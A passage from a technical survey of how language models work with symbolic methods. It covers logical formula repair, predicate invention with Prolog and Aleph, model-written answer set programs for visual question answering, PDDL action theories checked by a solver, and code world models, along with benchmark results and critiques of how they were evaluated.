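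The benchmark also shows how losing the minimality guarantee can hurt generalisation. Batzoglou generated each problem from a known formula and tested the models' formulas on five new worlds. Of GPT-5.4's formulas that fit the original worlds, 93% were also right on a new world if they were at most one symbol longer than the known formula, but only 25% if they were longer than that. The long formulas often describe the original worlds case by case. Longer formulas also did worse when Batzoglou compared formulas for the same problem, so the difference isn't just due to hard problems producing long answers. However, the known formulas come from a collection of fairly short templates, which favours short answers. Brevity might matter less in a domain whose true rules are long.

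### Repairing the model's formulas

Hypothesis Frontier is a system that repairs a model's formula before asking for another (Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*). It works on the main version of INDUCTION and makes up to six calls to the model per problem:

1. The model writes a formula, and the system checks it on every labelled object.
2. If the formula includes objects it shouldn't, the system looks for a condition to add with "and". If it leaves out objects it should include, the system looks for an alternative to add with "or". It can also change or delete parts of the formula.
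3. It keeps a repair only if the new formula makes fewer errors, or makes equally many and is simpler.
4. If a formula fits all the labels, the system tries to shorten it without changing its answer for any labelled object.
5. The best formula so far goes into the next prompt, along with its remaining errors.

The checker guarantees that the best formula never gets worse on the labelled objects. The final formula may still not be the shortest possible, and shortening a formula may change its meaning in other worlds.

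For comparison, Batzoglou gave the same models the original prompt repeatedly, with the same limit on rounds, and kept the best answer. Hypothesis Frontier solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points, although in two the difference could be due to chance. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the share of all problems for which the final formula was right on every new world.

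| Problems and model | Fits, repeated prompts | Fits, Hypothesis Frontier | Right on new worlds, repeated prompts | Right on new worlds, Hypothesis Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 problems, Kimi K2.7 Code | 48.3% | 64.7% | 34.7% | 39.0% |
| 64 hard problems, GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| 64 hard problems, GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| 64 hard problems, Grok 4.5 | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |

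Most of the improvement was in fitting the labels. The share of hard problems where GPT-5.6 Terra's formula fit the labels rose by 25 percentage points, but the share where it was right on all the new worlds rose by only about 5. Grok 4.5's formulas fit the labels on more problems but were right on all the new worlds less often. The repairs may be part of the reason, since adding an "or" can correct the remaining errors without bringing the formula closer to the concept.

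The search designed around the benchmark's concepts fit 59.7% of the 300 problems, fewer than Hypothesis Frontier did with Kimi K2.7 Code, but it was right on all the new worlds for 54.3%, compared with 39.0% for Hypothesis Frontier. Its formulas were short because it looked for the kinds of concept that the benchmark contains. It fit only 28.1% of the 64 hard problems and was right on new worlds for 25.0%, which is below both GPT-5.6 models. Neither comparison matched the amount of computation.

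Batzoglou also tried running Z3 first and calling the model only when Z3 failed. This found fitting formulas for more problems with fewer calls, but the formulas weren't always better. A system that stops at the first formula that fits will keep it even if it is wrong on new worlds. With the general Z3 search and Kimi K2.7 Code, the share of problems with a fitting formula rose from 64.7% to 68.7%, while the share with a formula that was right on new worlds fell from 39.0% to 33.0%.

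### Inventing predicates

ALBI and Hypothesis Frontier start with a fixed vocabulary. Sometimes that vocabulary can't express a reasonable rule until somebody adds a predicate. ILP researchers have long worked on predicate invention, but the results tend to be hard to read because programs give new predicates names like "inv_1". A language model can propose a predicate with a meaningful name and definition.

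In ADVENT, the language model only invents predicates, and an older ILP system called Aleph learns the rules. The model receives five positive and two negative examples and writes a predicate in Prolog. Prolog runs the predicate on sampled examples and lists the results for positives and negatives side by side. The model can then revise the predicate. Useful predicates go into a library for later tasks.

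Yu and colleagues tested ADVENT on nine types of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush. They disguised the hands as trains with five cars, so that the models would not simply recall the rules of poker. In poker terms, the vocabulary could only state that a hand contains a card and what the card's rank and suit are. Here is what ADVENT produced for one pair:

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :-
    exist_card(Hand, C1), exist_card(Hand, C2), C1 \= C2,
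    rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).

one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

The model wrote the first rule, and Aleph wrote the second. The condition `C1 \= C2` means that the two cards are different. Aleph could not introduce this condition itself, and without it any single card would count as a pair.

Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts with this vocabulary. It learned six when each card had a fixed position, but then one pair took ten rules, one for each pair of positions. The other results are averages over seven language models, with five runs per concept:

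| Method | Correct rules |
|---|---|
| Model invents predicates, no checking | 58% |
| Model criticizes its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog runs the predicates on examples (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the library | 67% |

Prolog's feedback helped the weaker models most. MiMo-V2-Omni, for example, went from 31% to 93%. The library of stored predicates helped with concepts that build on earlier ones, raising the result for straight flush by 31 percentage points. However, it lowered the result for plain flush by 9 points, probably because the predicates distracted the models.

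The comparison with ILP is uneven, since Aleph can't invent predicates and a person could have added a test for "different" in one line. Yu and colleagues also didn't ask the models to write the complete rules without Aleph, so the experiment doesn't show whether ILP was still needed. Aleph doesn't guarantee the smallest program, so ADVENT doesn't lose that guarantee.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls predicate invention with language models a research programme rather than a completed result. For example, ADVENT's rule for one pair also accepts three of a kind and a full house, because both contain two cards of the same rank. Yu and colleagues took the negative examples for each concept only from lower-ranked hands, and the only hands that rank below one pair have no two cards of the same rank, so no example could expose the error. A single three of a kind among the negatives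 would have exposed it.

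## Writing a whole theory as a logic program

The ILP tasks described so far mostly involve learning one concept at a time, such as a grandparent or a pair of cards. A domain theory has to cover many concepts that depend on one another. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model can write a whole theory by itself from an empty file. Each theory is an answer set program, which a solver uses to answer questions about pictures and videos by deriving every answer from written rules.

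### Is the frisbee yellow?

One of the pictures shows a man and a yellow frisbee. It comes with a list of its contents, and each question comes with a breakdown into steps. Written as facts, they look like this:

```
% Scene: a man and a yellow frisbee
object(2718).  has_attr(2718, class, frisbee).  has_attr(2718, color, yellow).
object(3141).  has_attr(3141, class, person).

% Question: "Is the frisbee yellow?"
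scene(0).  select(1, 0, frisbee).  verify_attr(2, 1, color, yellow).  end(2).
```

The numbers 2718 and 3141 stand for the two objects. The question has three steps, numbered 0 to 2: take the whole scene, select the frisbee, and verify that its colour is yellow. The theory has to define how each kind of step works. These five rules come from a theory that people wrote by hand (with shorter variable names here):

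```
state(T, X)  :- scene(T), object(X).
state(T, X)  :- select(T, S, Class), state(S, X), has_attr(X, class, Class).
bool(T, yes) :- verify_attr(T, S, Attr, Value), state(S, X), has_attr(X, Attr, Value).
bool(T, no)  :- verify_attr(T, S, Attr, Value), not bool(T, yes).
ans(V)       :- end(T), bool(T, V).
```

T is the current step, and S is the earlier step that it builds on. A solver called clingo combines the facts and the rules:

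1. At step 0, both objects are in play.
2. At step 1, only object 2718 remains, because its class is "frisbee".
3. At step 2, the colour of object 2718 is yellow, so the result is "yes".
4. Step 2 is the last one, so the solver derives `ans(yes)`.

In the rule for "no", `not` means "cannot be derived". If the frisbee were red, the solver could not derive "yes", so it would derive "no". It would also derive "no" if the picture contained no frisbee. A gap in the theory or the data can therefore produce a wrong answer. For example, if the annotations list a black phone but don't also label it as a device, the solver finds no device and answers "no" to "Is the device black?"

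Rules with `not` can also allow more than one set of conclusions. Suppose an unclear object is a cup unless it is a bowl, and a bowl unless it is a cup:

```
cup  :- not bowl.
bowl :- not cup.
```

We test whether a set of conclusions is an answer set by assuming that it is right and keeping only the rules whose conditions then hold. The set must satisfy these rules, and no smaller part of it may satisfy them. If we assume only "cup", the rule that concludes "cup" remains, so "cup" alone is an answer set. By the same reasoning, so is "bowl" alone. If we assume both, no rule remains to support either. If we assume neither, both rules remain but neither is satisfied. Unlike the frisbee program, which has only one answer set, this program therefore has two. An ASP solver lists both, whereas Prolog would go back and forth between the two rules forever.

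### Adding missing rules one example at a time

In earlier work, Eiter, Hadl and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Visual Question Answering Datasets*, had a language model extend a theory that was already partly complete. Their method works through the examples in turn:

1. If the theory gets an example wrong, GPT-4 receives the question, the scene and the right answer, and writes additional rules.
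2. The solver runs the extended theory. If it reports a syntax error or derives a wrong answer, GPT-4 can correct the rules.
3. The system tests the extended theory on every example it has already processed. If any of them fails, it discards the new rules.

The third step is called a regression test, and it prevents a repair for one question from breaking the answer to another.

Eiter and colleagues used two datasets. CLEVR has computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, and its questions require long chains of steps. GQA has real photographs, with a much larger vocabulary of objects, properties and relations. For each dataset they took a complete handwritten theory, deleted some rules, and had GPT-4 restore them. Without the rules for `select`, accuracy on GQA was 9.5%, and GPT-4's new rules raised it to 99.9%. Random deletions were harder to repair:

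| Rules deleted | GQA before | GQA after | CLEVR before | CLEVR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.6% | 94.7% | 46.6% | 70.8% |
| 20% | 63.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 47.5% | 0% | 23.9% |

(The GQA theory started out better with 20% of its rules missing than with 10%, because some rules affect many more questions than others.)

The test included only questions that the complete theory had answered correctly. A score of 100% would therefore mean that GPT-4 had restored all of the complete theory's answers to these questions, so the scores aren't comparable with those of the 2026 study.

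### An empty file and one hour

Higuera Ruiz and colleagues removed the partial theory and the fixed order of steps. In each run, the model gets an empty file, 100 training examples with their answers, and a command that runs the solver on one example at a time. The command reports which answers the theory derived and which answer was expected, but not which rule is at fault. The prompt doesn't explain ASP. The model decides which examples to look at, when to test and when to stop, within a one-hour limit. It doesn't have to run a regression test. The finished theory then answers 200 held-out questions.

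They tested nine models on CLEVR, GQA and CLEVRER, a set of short videos of colliding objects with questions about what happened, what will happen next and what would have happened otherwise. Each result is an average of three runs, with different examples in each run:

| Author of the theory | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER | Rules for GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 175 |
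| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 343 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 274 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 237 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.2% | 85.0% | 39.8% | 105 |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | none | 57 |

The other three models rarely produced a working theory. In all 24 of its runs, gpt-oss-120b stopped after one or two commands without writing a rule.

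Three of the four largest models matched the handwritten theory on CLEVR and beat it on GQA. If only one candidate theory is tested and it answers all 200 held-out questions correctly, its error rate on further questions of the same kind is at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

In some runs, the models could also read handwritten theories for the other datasets. This changed the results of Sonnet, Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro by at most 3.4 percentage points, but lowered GPT-5's by 3 to 19 points. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues don't know why, though they noticed that GPT-5 wrote shorter theories when it could read the handwritten ones.

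They also had three of the models write a theory in a single attempt, from ten examples and without the solver:

| Model | CLEVR, single attempt | CLEVR, with solver | GQA, single attempt | GQA, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 100% | 0% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 100% | 46.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 98.7% | 50.2% | 41.8% |

The scores of 0% come from theories that the solver could not run. Working with the solver usually raised scores considerably, although the models also had more examples in that setting. GPT-5 on GQA is the exception, and Higuera Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the refinement loop made its theories worse. The evidence for this is thin, because each kind of run was done only three times and GPT-5's scores with the solver had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. A gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

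### Missing answers and wrong answers

A theory can fail on a question in four ways. It may contain a syntax error, the solver may be unable to fill in its variables, it may yield no answer, or it may yield a wrong one. The difference between the last two matters most to anyone who relies on the theory, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one, whereas a missing answer shows where the theory is incomplete. Somebody can then add a rule or ask a person instead.

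Across all settings, DeepSeek V4 Flash's theories gave no answer to 32.2% of questions and a wrong answer to 5.3%. Sonnet's theories gave no answer to 0.2% and a wrong answer to 2.3%. The other two high-scoring models show the same pattern as Sonnet, so most of the remaining errors in the best theories are wrong answers, which users can't tell from correct ones.

Higuera Ruiz and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low score on GQA mainly to missing answers. The figures for all datasets combined don't establish this, because GPT-5's theories gave no answer to 13.5% of questions and a wrong answer to 14.0%. Missing answers could still be the main problem on GQA, which accounts for more than half of GPT-5's errors.

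### What counts as a right answer

The models wrote only the reasoning part of the system. The datasets supplied accurate lists of what each picture contains and broke each question into steps. When Eiter and colleagues combined a handwritten GQA theory with software that recognizes objects in the photographs, the system answered 39.5% of 12,578 questions correctly, even though the questions were still broken into steps for it. High scores for the theories therefore don't mean that the complete system would reliably answer questions about new photographs.

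The scoring is also lenient on open questions, such as those about a colour, which count as right if the correct answer is among those the theory derives. A theory that derived every colour for every object would get every colour question right, and the prompt had to forbid this explicitly. A yes/no question counts as right only if the theory commits to the correct answer.

One of Sonnet's GQA theories, which got all 200 held-out questions right, benefits from the same leniency on a smaller scale. It includes a list of plurals, so it derives both "horse" and "horses" when a question asks for an animal's name. It also infers that a scene is indoors if there is a door or window and outdoors if there is sky, so it derives both answers for a photograph of a house under a blue sky. These rules don't break the ban on deriving every possible answer, but requiring a single answer to every question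 would show how much they add to the score.

### What the examples contribute

Eiter and colleagues describe their method as drawing out knowledge already in the model, with the examples as a guide. The finished theories contain knowledge from both the model and the examples. Sonnet's GQA theory includes rules that nightstands are furniture, that "he" can refer to a man or a boy, and that the plural of "knife" is "knives". A hundred examples would hardly cover all of this, so much of it must come from the model. But the model has to infer from the examples what a step such as `relate` means in the dataset and in which order the step lists its arguments.

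Some rules probably combine both sources. According to a comment in Sonnet's theory, its list of devices makes up for inconsistent labels in the data. Perhaps a phone without the label "device" caused a wrong answer, and the model then added laptops, tablets and televisions from its general knowledge.

The models may also have drawn on memory, since Eiter and colleagues had published their CLEVR theory online, where it could have entered the training data. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues kept the models from opening the handwritten theory for the dataset at hand, but this could not prevent them from recalling it. The CLEVRER results are better evidence that the models can write a theory without a precedent, because three models scored above 92% and Higuera Ruiz and colleagues know of no public handwritten ASP theory for that dataset.

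An experiment could separate these sources by replacing words such as "frisbee" and "furniture" with arbitrary codes, as Benterki and colleagues did with ALBI's predicates. The model would then have to get everything specific to the subject from the examples. Any drop in accuracy would indicate how much its knowledge of frisbees and furniture had contributed.

### Describing the model or describing the domain

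People turn a language model into a logic program either to get rules that are true of the subject or to reproduce the model's behaviour, for instance to predict its answers or find its mistakes. Agreement with the model is usually called fidelity.

Suppose a model consistently answers as if every end table weighs 5. A faithful program has to include this rule, even though it is false. Correcting the weights would make the program more accurate about furniture but less faithful to the model. For yes/no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and a theory that is right 95% of the time can agree on at most 85% of the answers. This limit falls as the theory becomes more accurate, reaching 80% for a theory that is always right.

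The two purposes also need different checks. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the program's answers with the model's on new questions, while testing whether the rules are true requires comparing the program's answers with recorded facts. In machine learning, "distillation" usually means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, so it concerns fidelity. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues use the word differently, because they score their theories against the datasets' answers. A model that revises its rules after reading the expected answers will move towards those answers, whatever it would have answered by itself. So a theory's score of 98.8% is weak evidence of how Sonnet would answer the same questions directly.

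A high score doesn't show that each rule is true of the domain either. Sonnet's GQA theory has a rule for comparing two objects that doesn't use the property being compared. It returns the first object if the question is marked "true" and the second if it is marked "false", which a comment in the theory describes as a simplification. One of Opus's CLEVRER theories scored 97% but only approximates what would happen if an object were removed. It deletes every event that involves the object and every later event linked to those by a chain of shared objects. If ball A brushes ball B just before B hits ball C, the theory implies that B would not have hit C without A, even though it might have.

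### Checking 343 rules by hand

Because the theories are written out, a person can find such rules by reading. The difficulty depends only partly on a theory's length. In one of Opus's CLEVR theories, 40 of about 100 rules only list the kinds of step a question can have, and a reader can check them at a glance. Length also reflects style, since Sonnet's CLEVR theories averaged 70 rules and DeepSeek V4 Pro's averaged 132, and both scored 100%. Opus's GQA theories are harder to check because they averaged 343 rules, six times as many as the handwritten theory, and rules can interact even when they are far apart in the file.

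Sonnet's GQA theory, the one that got all 200 held-out questions right, contains an error of this sort. Here are three of its rules, again with simplified names:

```
has_attr(X, name, P) :- object(X), has_attr(X, name, V), plural_form(V, P).
kind(T, V)           :- all_same(T, S, class), node_set(S, X), has_attr(X, name, V).
conflict(T)          :- kind(T, V), kind(T, W), V != W.
```

The first rule gives every horse a second name, "horses". The other two rules are for questions such as "Are all the animals the same kind?" They collect the animals' names and report a conflict if two names differ. In a picture of only horses, the names are "horse" and "horses", so the theory wrongly derives that the animals are not all the same kind. It gets the right answer for sheep because the singular and plural are the same word.

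Each of these rules looks reasonable by itself. The derivation is valid, so the solver reports nothing, and none of the 200 held-out questions exposed the error. A careful reader can find it only by noticing that a rule about plurals affects a rule about kinds of animal. A theory of 343 rules has more than 58,000 pairs. Most don't interact, but nobody can be expected to check them all.

### Testing whether people understand a learned program

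Experiments can test whether people understand a theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts that in 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three standards for a learning program. Weak learning improves the program's predictions, and strong learning also expresses what the program has learned in explicit symbols. Ultra-strong learning conveys it to people in a form they can use. The usual test is whether people who receive the explanation do better on new problems than people who study only the examples.

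By this test, an explanation can do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used strategies learned by an ILP system to teach people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An explanation helped if the underlying theory was short and easy to carry out. Otherwise, it left people worse off than those who had learned by themselves. Shortcuts make a theory easier to carry out. For example, a player can win in two moves by making two lines that each need one more mark while the opponent has no such line. The player can check for this by looking at the board, without imagining every reply.

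Experts had written the explanations for such trials by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this with a system called LENS. An ILP system learned five small Prolog programs for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Two language models described the programs in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models, two of which had written explanations themselves, scored the results. Human experts then made the final choice from the top-scoring quarter.

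The programs implement the strategy of choosing the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one part from the other seven yields 0.54 bits. The trial scored people's choices by this measure. It recruited 150 people and excluded six who took too long. Of the others, 40 studied examples without an explanation, 62 received the explanations from LENS, and 42 received short explanations by experts. All then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in a sorted list.

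The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Ai and colleagues then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. Among them, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given explanations from LENS or none, while those given LENS explanations did no better than those given none. Ai and colleagues present this finding as exploratory. It comes from one of several ways of dividing the participants, with fewer than 20 people per condition on average, so it needs to be tested in a separate trial.

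Ai and colleagues suspect that LENS's explanations were too long for the task. The explanation about choosing a test introduces four named strategies and five steps for applying them, although the main idea fits in one sentence. The judge models did not penalize the length, and they rated LENS's explanations above the handwritten ones that had helped people in earlier trials.

The trial measured whether people could apply a strategy, which is easier to test than whether they could find a false rule in a long theory. But it suggests that a language model's plain-English summary can't replace reading the rules, because the summary can be wrong too. A model working without the rest of the system wrote one explanation whose strategy was to count the parts before and after each test point, which fails in circuits with branches. The three judges still gave this explanation 8, 6 and 9 points, and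 the experts who made the final choice had to reject other high-scoring explanations for ignoring the structure of the circuit.

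## Writing theories of action and testing them

The theories for questions about photographs describe static scenes. A planning program needs an action theory, a domain theory that states when each action is possible (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects).

Here are two actions from Blocks World, written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems:

```
(:action pickup
  :parameters (?x)
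  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))

(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A robot hand can pick up a block if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. It can stack block x on block y if it is holding x and nothing is on top of y. Each action changes only what is listed in its effects. If blocks a and b are both on the table, a planner can get a onto b by picking up a, which makes "holding a" true, and then stacking it.

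If such a theory omits the condition `(clear ?y)`, a planner could put two blocks directly on top of the same block, which Blocks World doesn't allow. An unnecessary precondition or a missing effect rules out plans that would work. VAL detects neither kind of mistake because it assumes the theory is correct.

### Corrections by people

Kambhampati and colleagues suggested that an expert write the action theory with a language model's help. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had already tried this in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) with 41 actions, about half of them for a one-armed household robot. GPT-4 wrote each action's preconditions and effects from a short description, inventing the vocabulary as it went.

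Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the result. Three were syntax errors, which a program can detect. The other 56 were factual, such as letting the robot pick up an object that might have something stacked on it. GPT-4 corrected all of these after 59 messages in plain English.

A conventional planner then used the corrected theories to solve 95% of the household tasks and all the tasks in a delivery domain. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks. With feedback from VAL based on the same corrected theories, it solved 48% and 33%, respectively. However, correcting each factual error had required a person who could recognize a wrong line by reading it.

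### Tasks with a plan and tasks without one

Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, replaced this reader with a solver. Their system, EgRAT, applies the division of labour from LLM-Modulo to the action theory itself:

1. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, receives a description of the domain in words and a list of names for its actions and conditions. It writes the preconditions and effects.
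2. The system combines the theory with a task, which consists of a starting situation and a goal. It translates both into statements that are either true or false, such as "the hand stacks a on b at step 1". A satisfiability solver then determines whether all the statements can be true together. If they can, the solution is a plan.
3. The system does this for 20 tasks. Ten of them have a plan, and if the solver can't find one, the theory is too strict. The other ten have no plan, and if the solver finds one anyway, the theory is too permissive.
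4. The system picks one failed task, works out which statements caused the failure, and returns them to GPT-5.2 in words.

The loop runs for up to 10 rounds, and the system keeps the best theory so far. Each translation covers a fixed number of steps, so if a theory passes an impossible task, this shows only that it allows no plan up to that length.

### A false precondition for "stack"

To explain a failure, EgRAT looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of statements that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. A faulty theory can contain several such subsets, and the one EgRAT finds isn't necessarily the smallest.

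In an example from the paper, blocks a and b are on the table and the goal is to have a on b. The task comes with the expected plan, which is to pick up a and then stack it on b. Suppose the theory wrongly adds that a block must be on the table when the hand stacks it. Four statements then conflict:

1. The hand picks up a at step 0 (from the expected plan).
2. The hand stacks a on b at step 1 (from the expected plan).
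3. If the hand picks up a at step 0, a is not on the table at step 1 (an effect of "pickup").
4. If the hand stacks a on b at step 1, a is on the table at step 1 (a precondition of "stack").

The first and third statements imply that block a is off the table at step 1, and the other two imply that it is on the table. The system treats the task as correct, so the theory must be wrong. It therefore gives GPT-5.2 the task and the two statements from the theory in general form: picking up a block takes it off the table, and stacking a block requires it to be on the table. It also tells GPT-5.2 that at least one of these two statements is wrong.

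Logic can't determine which part of the theory is wrong. If GPT-5.2 deleted the effect of "pickup" instead of the false precondition, block a would count as on the table even while the hand held it, and this task would still pass. An impossible task could expose the mistake, such as one whose goal is for a to be on b and on the table at the same time. Without such a task, GPT-5.2 has to rely on what it knows about blocks to choose the right deletion. EITHER used its examples to make the same kind of choice.

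Impossible tasks work the opposite way, revealing an error when the solver finds a plan. Suppose that, in the theory, the hand can take a block off another only if the block is *not* clear. In one impossible task, a starts on b and is not clear, and the goal is for the hand to hold a. The solver finds a plan, and the system extracts the statements that let the plan reach the goal, which are the reversed precondition and the effect that the hand ends up holding the block.

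### Results with corrupted descriptions

Vasileiou and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-5.2 bad descriptions. They removed, added or reversed a share of the preconditions and effects, set at 40%, 60% or 80%. Four of their six domains are standard planning benchmarks. They invented the other two, in which an ant crosses a grid and somebody opens and locks windows. For comparison, they ran a version that only reported which task had failed. The table shows the best scores out of 20, averaged over five runs and rounded:

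| Domain | With explanations (40%, 60%, 80%) | Without explanations (40%, 60%, 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 20, 20, 20 | 19, 10, 10 |
| Logistics | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Miconic | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 12, 10 |
| Ant | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 10, 11 |
| Window | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 10 |
| Mystery | 16, 13, 12 | 10, 10, 9 |

With explanations, 15 of the 18 settings reached a score of 20, after 6.4 rounds on average. Without them, only 3 did. A theory in which no action is ever possible scores 10, because it passes all ten impossible tasks. Most of the runs without explanations ended with theories of this kind, which solved none of the other tasks.

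Mystery has the same structure as Blocks World but uses names such as "harmony" and "feast". GPT-5.2's theories solved all ten possible tasks at both 40% and 60% corruption, but they rejected only six of the impossible tasks at 40% and three at 60%. Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that the names kept the model from using its knowledge of blocks. They also report that the scores were still rising when the ten rounds ended, so more rounds might have helped.

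If they are right about the names, the success in Blocks World is weaker evidence for the loop than it seems. GPT-5.2 was surely trained on the textbook theory of Blocks World, and a few explanations may have been enough to make it discard the corrupted description and reproduce that theory. The two invented domains can't settle this, because anyone who knows what windows and locks are can guess most of the rules. A stronger test would use an invented domain with meaningless names. ALBI's language models managed without meaningful names, but they did not start from a false description.

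### Who knows which tasks are impossible?

Somebody has to write the 20 tasks and know which of them have a plan. Vasileiou and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest generating tasks from records of actions and their outcomes. Such records would mostly help with the possible tasks, since one success proves that a task can be done, but no number of failures rules out another plan. To be sure that a task is impossible, one normally needs a correct theory, which is what the method is supposed to produce. In everyday domains, people can often tell without a written theory, for example that a locked window won't open.

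The paper scores the final theories on the same tasks used to revise them and describes no held-out tasks. It calls a theory that passes all 20 tasks "fully correct", but passing shows only that the theory fits those tasks. For example, a theory could lack the condition that a block can be stacked only on a block with nothing on top of it. It would still pass all 20 tasks unless one of the impossible tasks depended on this condition, for instance by asking for two blocks on the same block. Even 20 new tasks would be a fairly weak test, since a theory that passed them all could still be wrong on up to 14% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Comparing the final theories line by line with the published theories for the benchmark domains would have been more informative.

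### Programs that predict what happens next

A program that can act in an environment can collect its own data by recording transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A code world model is a program, usually in Python, that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) scores a code world model by the share of recorded transitions it predicts correctly.

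Suppose a robot in a corridor has tried to move right three times. It got from cell 1 to cell 2 and from cell 2 to cell 3, and then it stayed in cell 3. This program fits all three transitions:

```
def step(cell, action):
    if action == "right":
        return min(cell + 1, 3)
    return cell
```

A planner can now run the program on many action sequences and choose the one with the best predicted result, without moving the robot. But another program, in which a locked door at the end of cell 3 opens if the robot is carrying a key, would fit the record equally well. The robot has never carried a key to cell 3, so no recorded transition distinguishes the two programs.

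WorldCoder was an early system of this kind. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) tested it on grid worlds and planning tasks in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), WorldCoder stores every transition it observes, and a language model revises the program until it accounts for all of them. WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planning with the finished program requires no further calls to the language model.

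Tang and colleagues also required the program to be optimistic, meaning it must imply that the agent can obtain a reward. In the corridor, a program with a wall after cell 3 and no reward anywhere would fail this requirement, but one with a reward behind a door would meet it. The second program gives the agent a reason to look for a key and try the door. If that program is wrong, the attempt produces a transition that refutes it.

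### Learning the rules of a game

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the method to games with chance and hidden cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program for each game from a description of its rules and records of five plays. The system tested the program's predictions against every recorded transition and returned failed tests to the model. A planner then chose each move by simulating 1,000 continuations in the finished program.

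In the five games without hidden information, the planner did about as well with these programs as with the games' real code. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Gemini chose moves itself, in nine of the ten games, four of which were invented for the study. The result for gin rummy, one of the nine, means little because Gemini played it very badly. After 500 calls to the model, the gin rummy program still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong.

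Games with hidden cards also need a function that guesses what a player can't see. The system can test a guess by replaying it in the program and comparing the result with what the player saw. In the hardest setting, the records showed only one player's side of the game. In that setting, the function for a bargaining game passed every test on the recorded games but only 67% of the tests on new ones.

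Later work has extended the approach. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains small models to write such game programs. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains a visual world in code, and a video model turns the world's state into pictures.

### Hundreds of small programs

A single program becomes hard to write when many things happen at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small ones. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at speed 2. Each program assigns probabilities to what it has an opinion about and treats everything else as equally likely. The system multiplies these probabilities, after raising each to a power θ that serves as the program's weight:

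```
p(next state) is proportional to  p1(next state)^θ1 × p2(next state)^θ2 × ...
```

Suppose the player is standing against a wall and presses "left". The first program assigns a 90% probability to moving and 10% to standing still. The second, which is about walls, assigns 10% to moving and 90% to standing still. With equal weights, the combined prediction is 50% for each. If the second program has weight 2 and the first has weight 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for standing still, which normalize to a 90% probability of standing still. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable and deletes programs whose weight is close to zero.

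Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games, starting from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. Montezuma's Revenge is difficult because the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before earning any points. PoE-World's planner reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on a rearranged map for which it had no demonstration. A planner using WorldCoder's model never reached the key, and neither did a standard learning method after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average and WorldCoder by 17, while the standard method won by 17 after 20 million steps. Both planners relied on software that lists the objects in each frame, which the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game.

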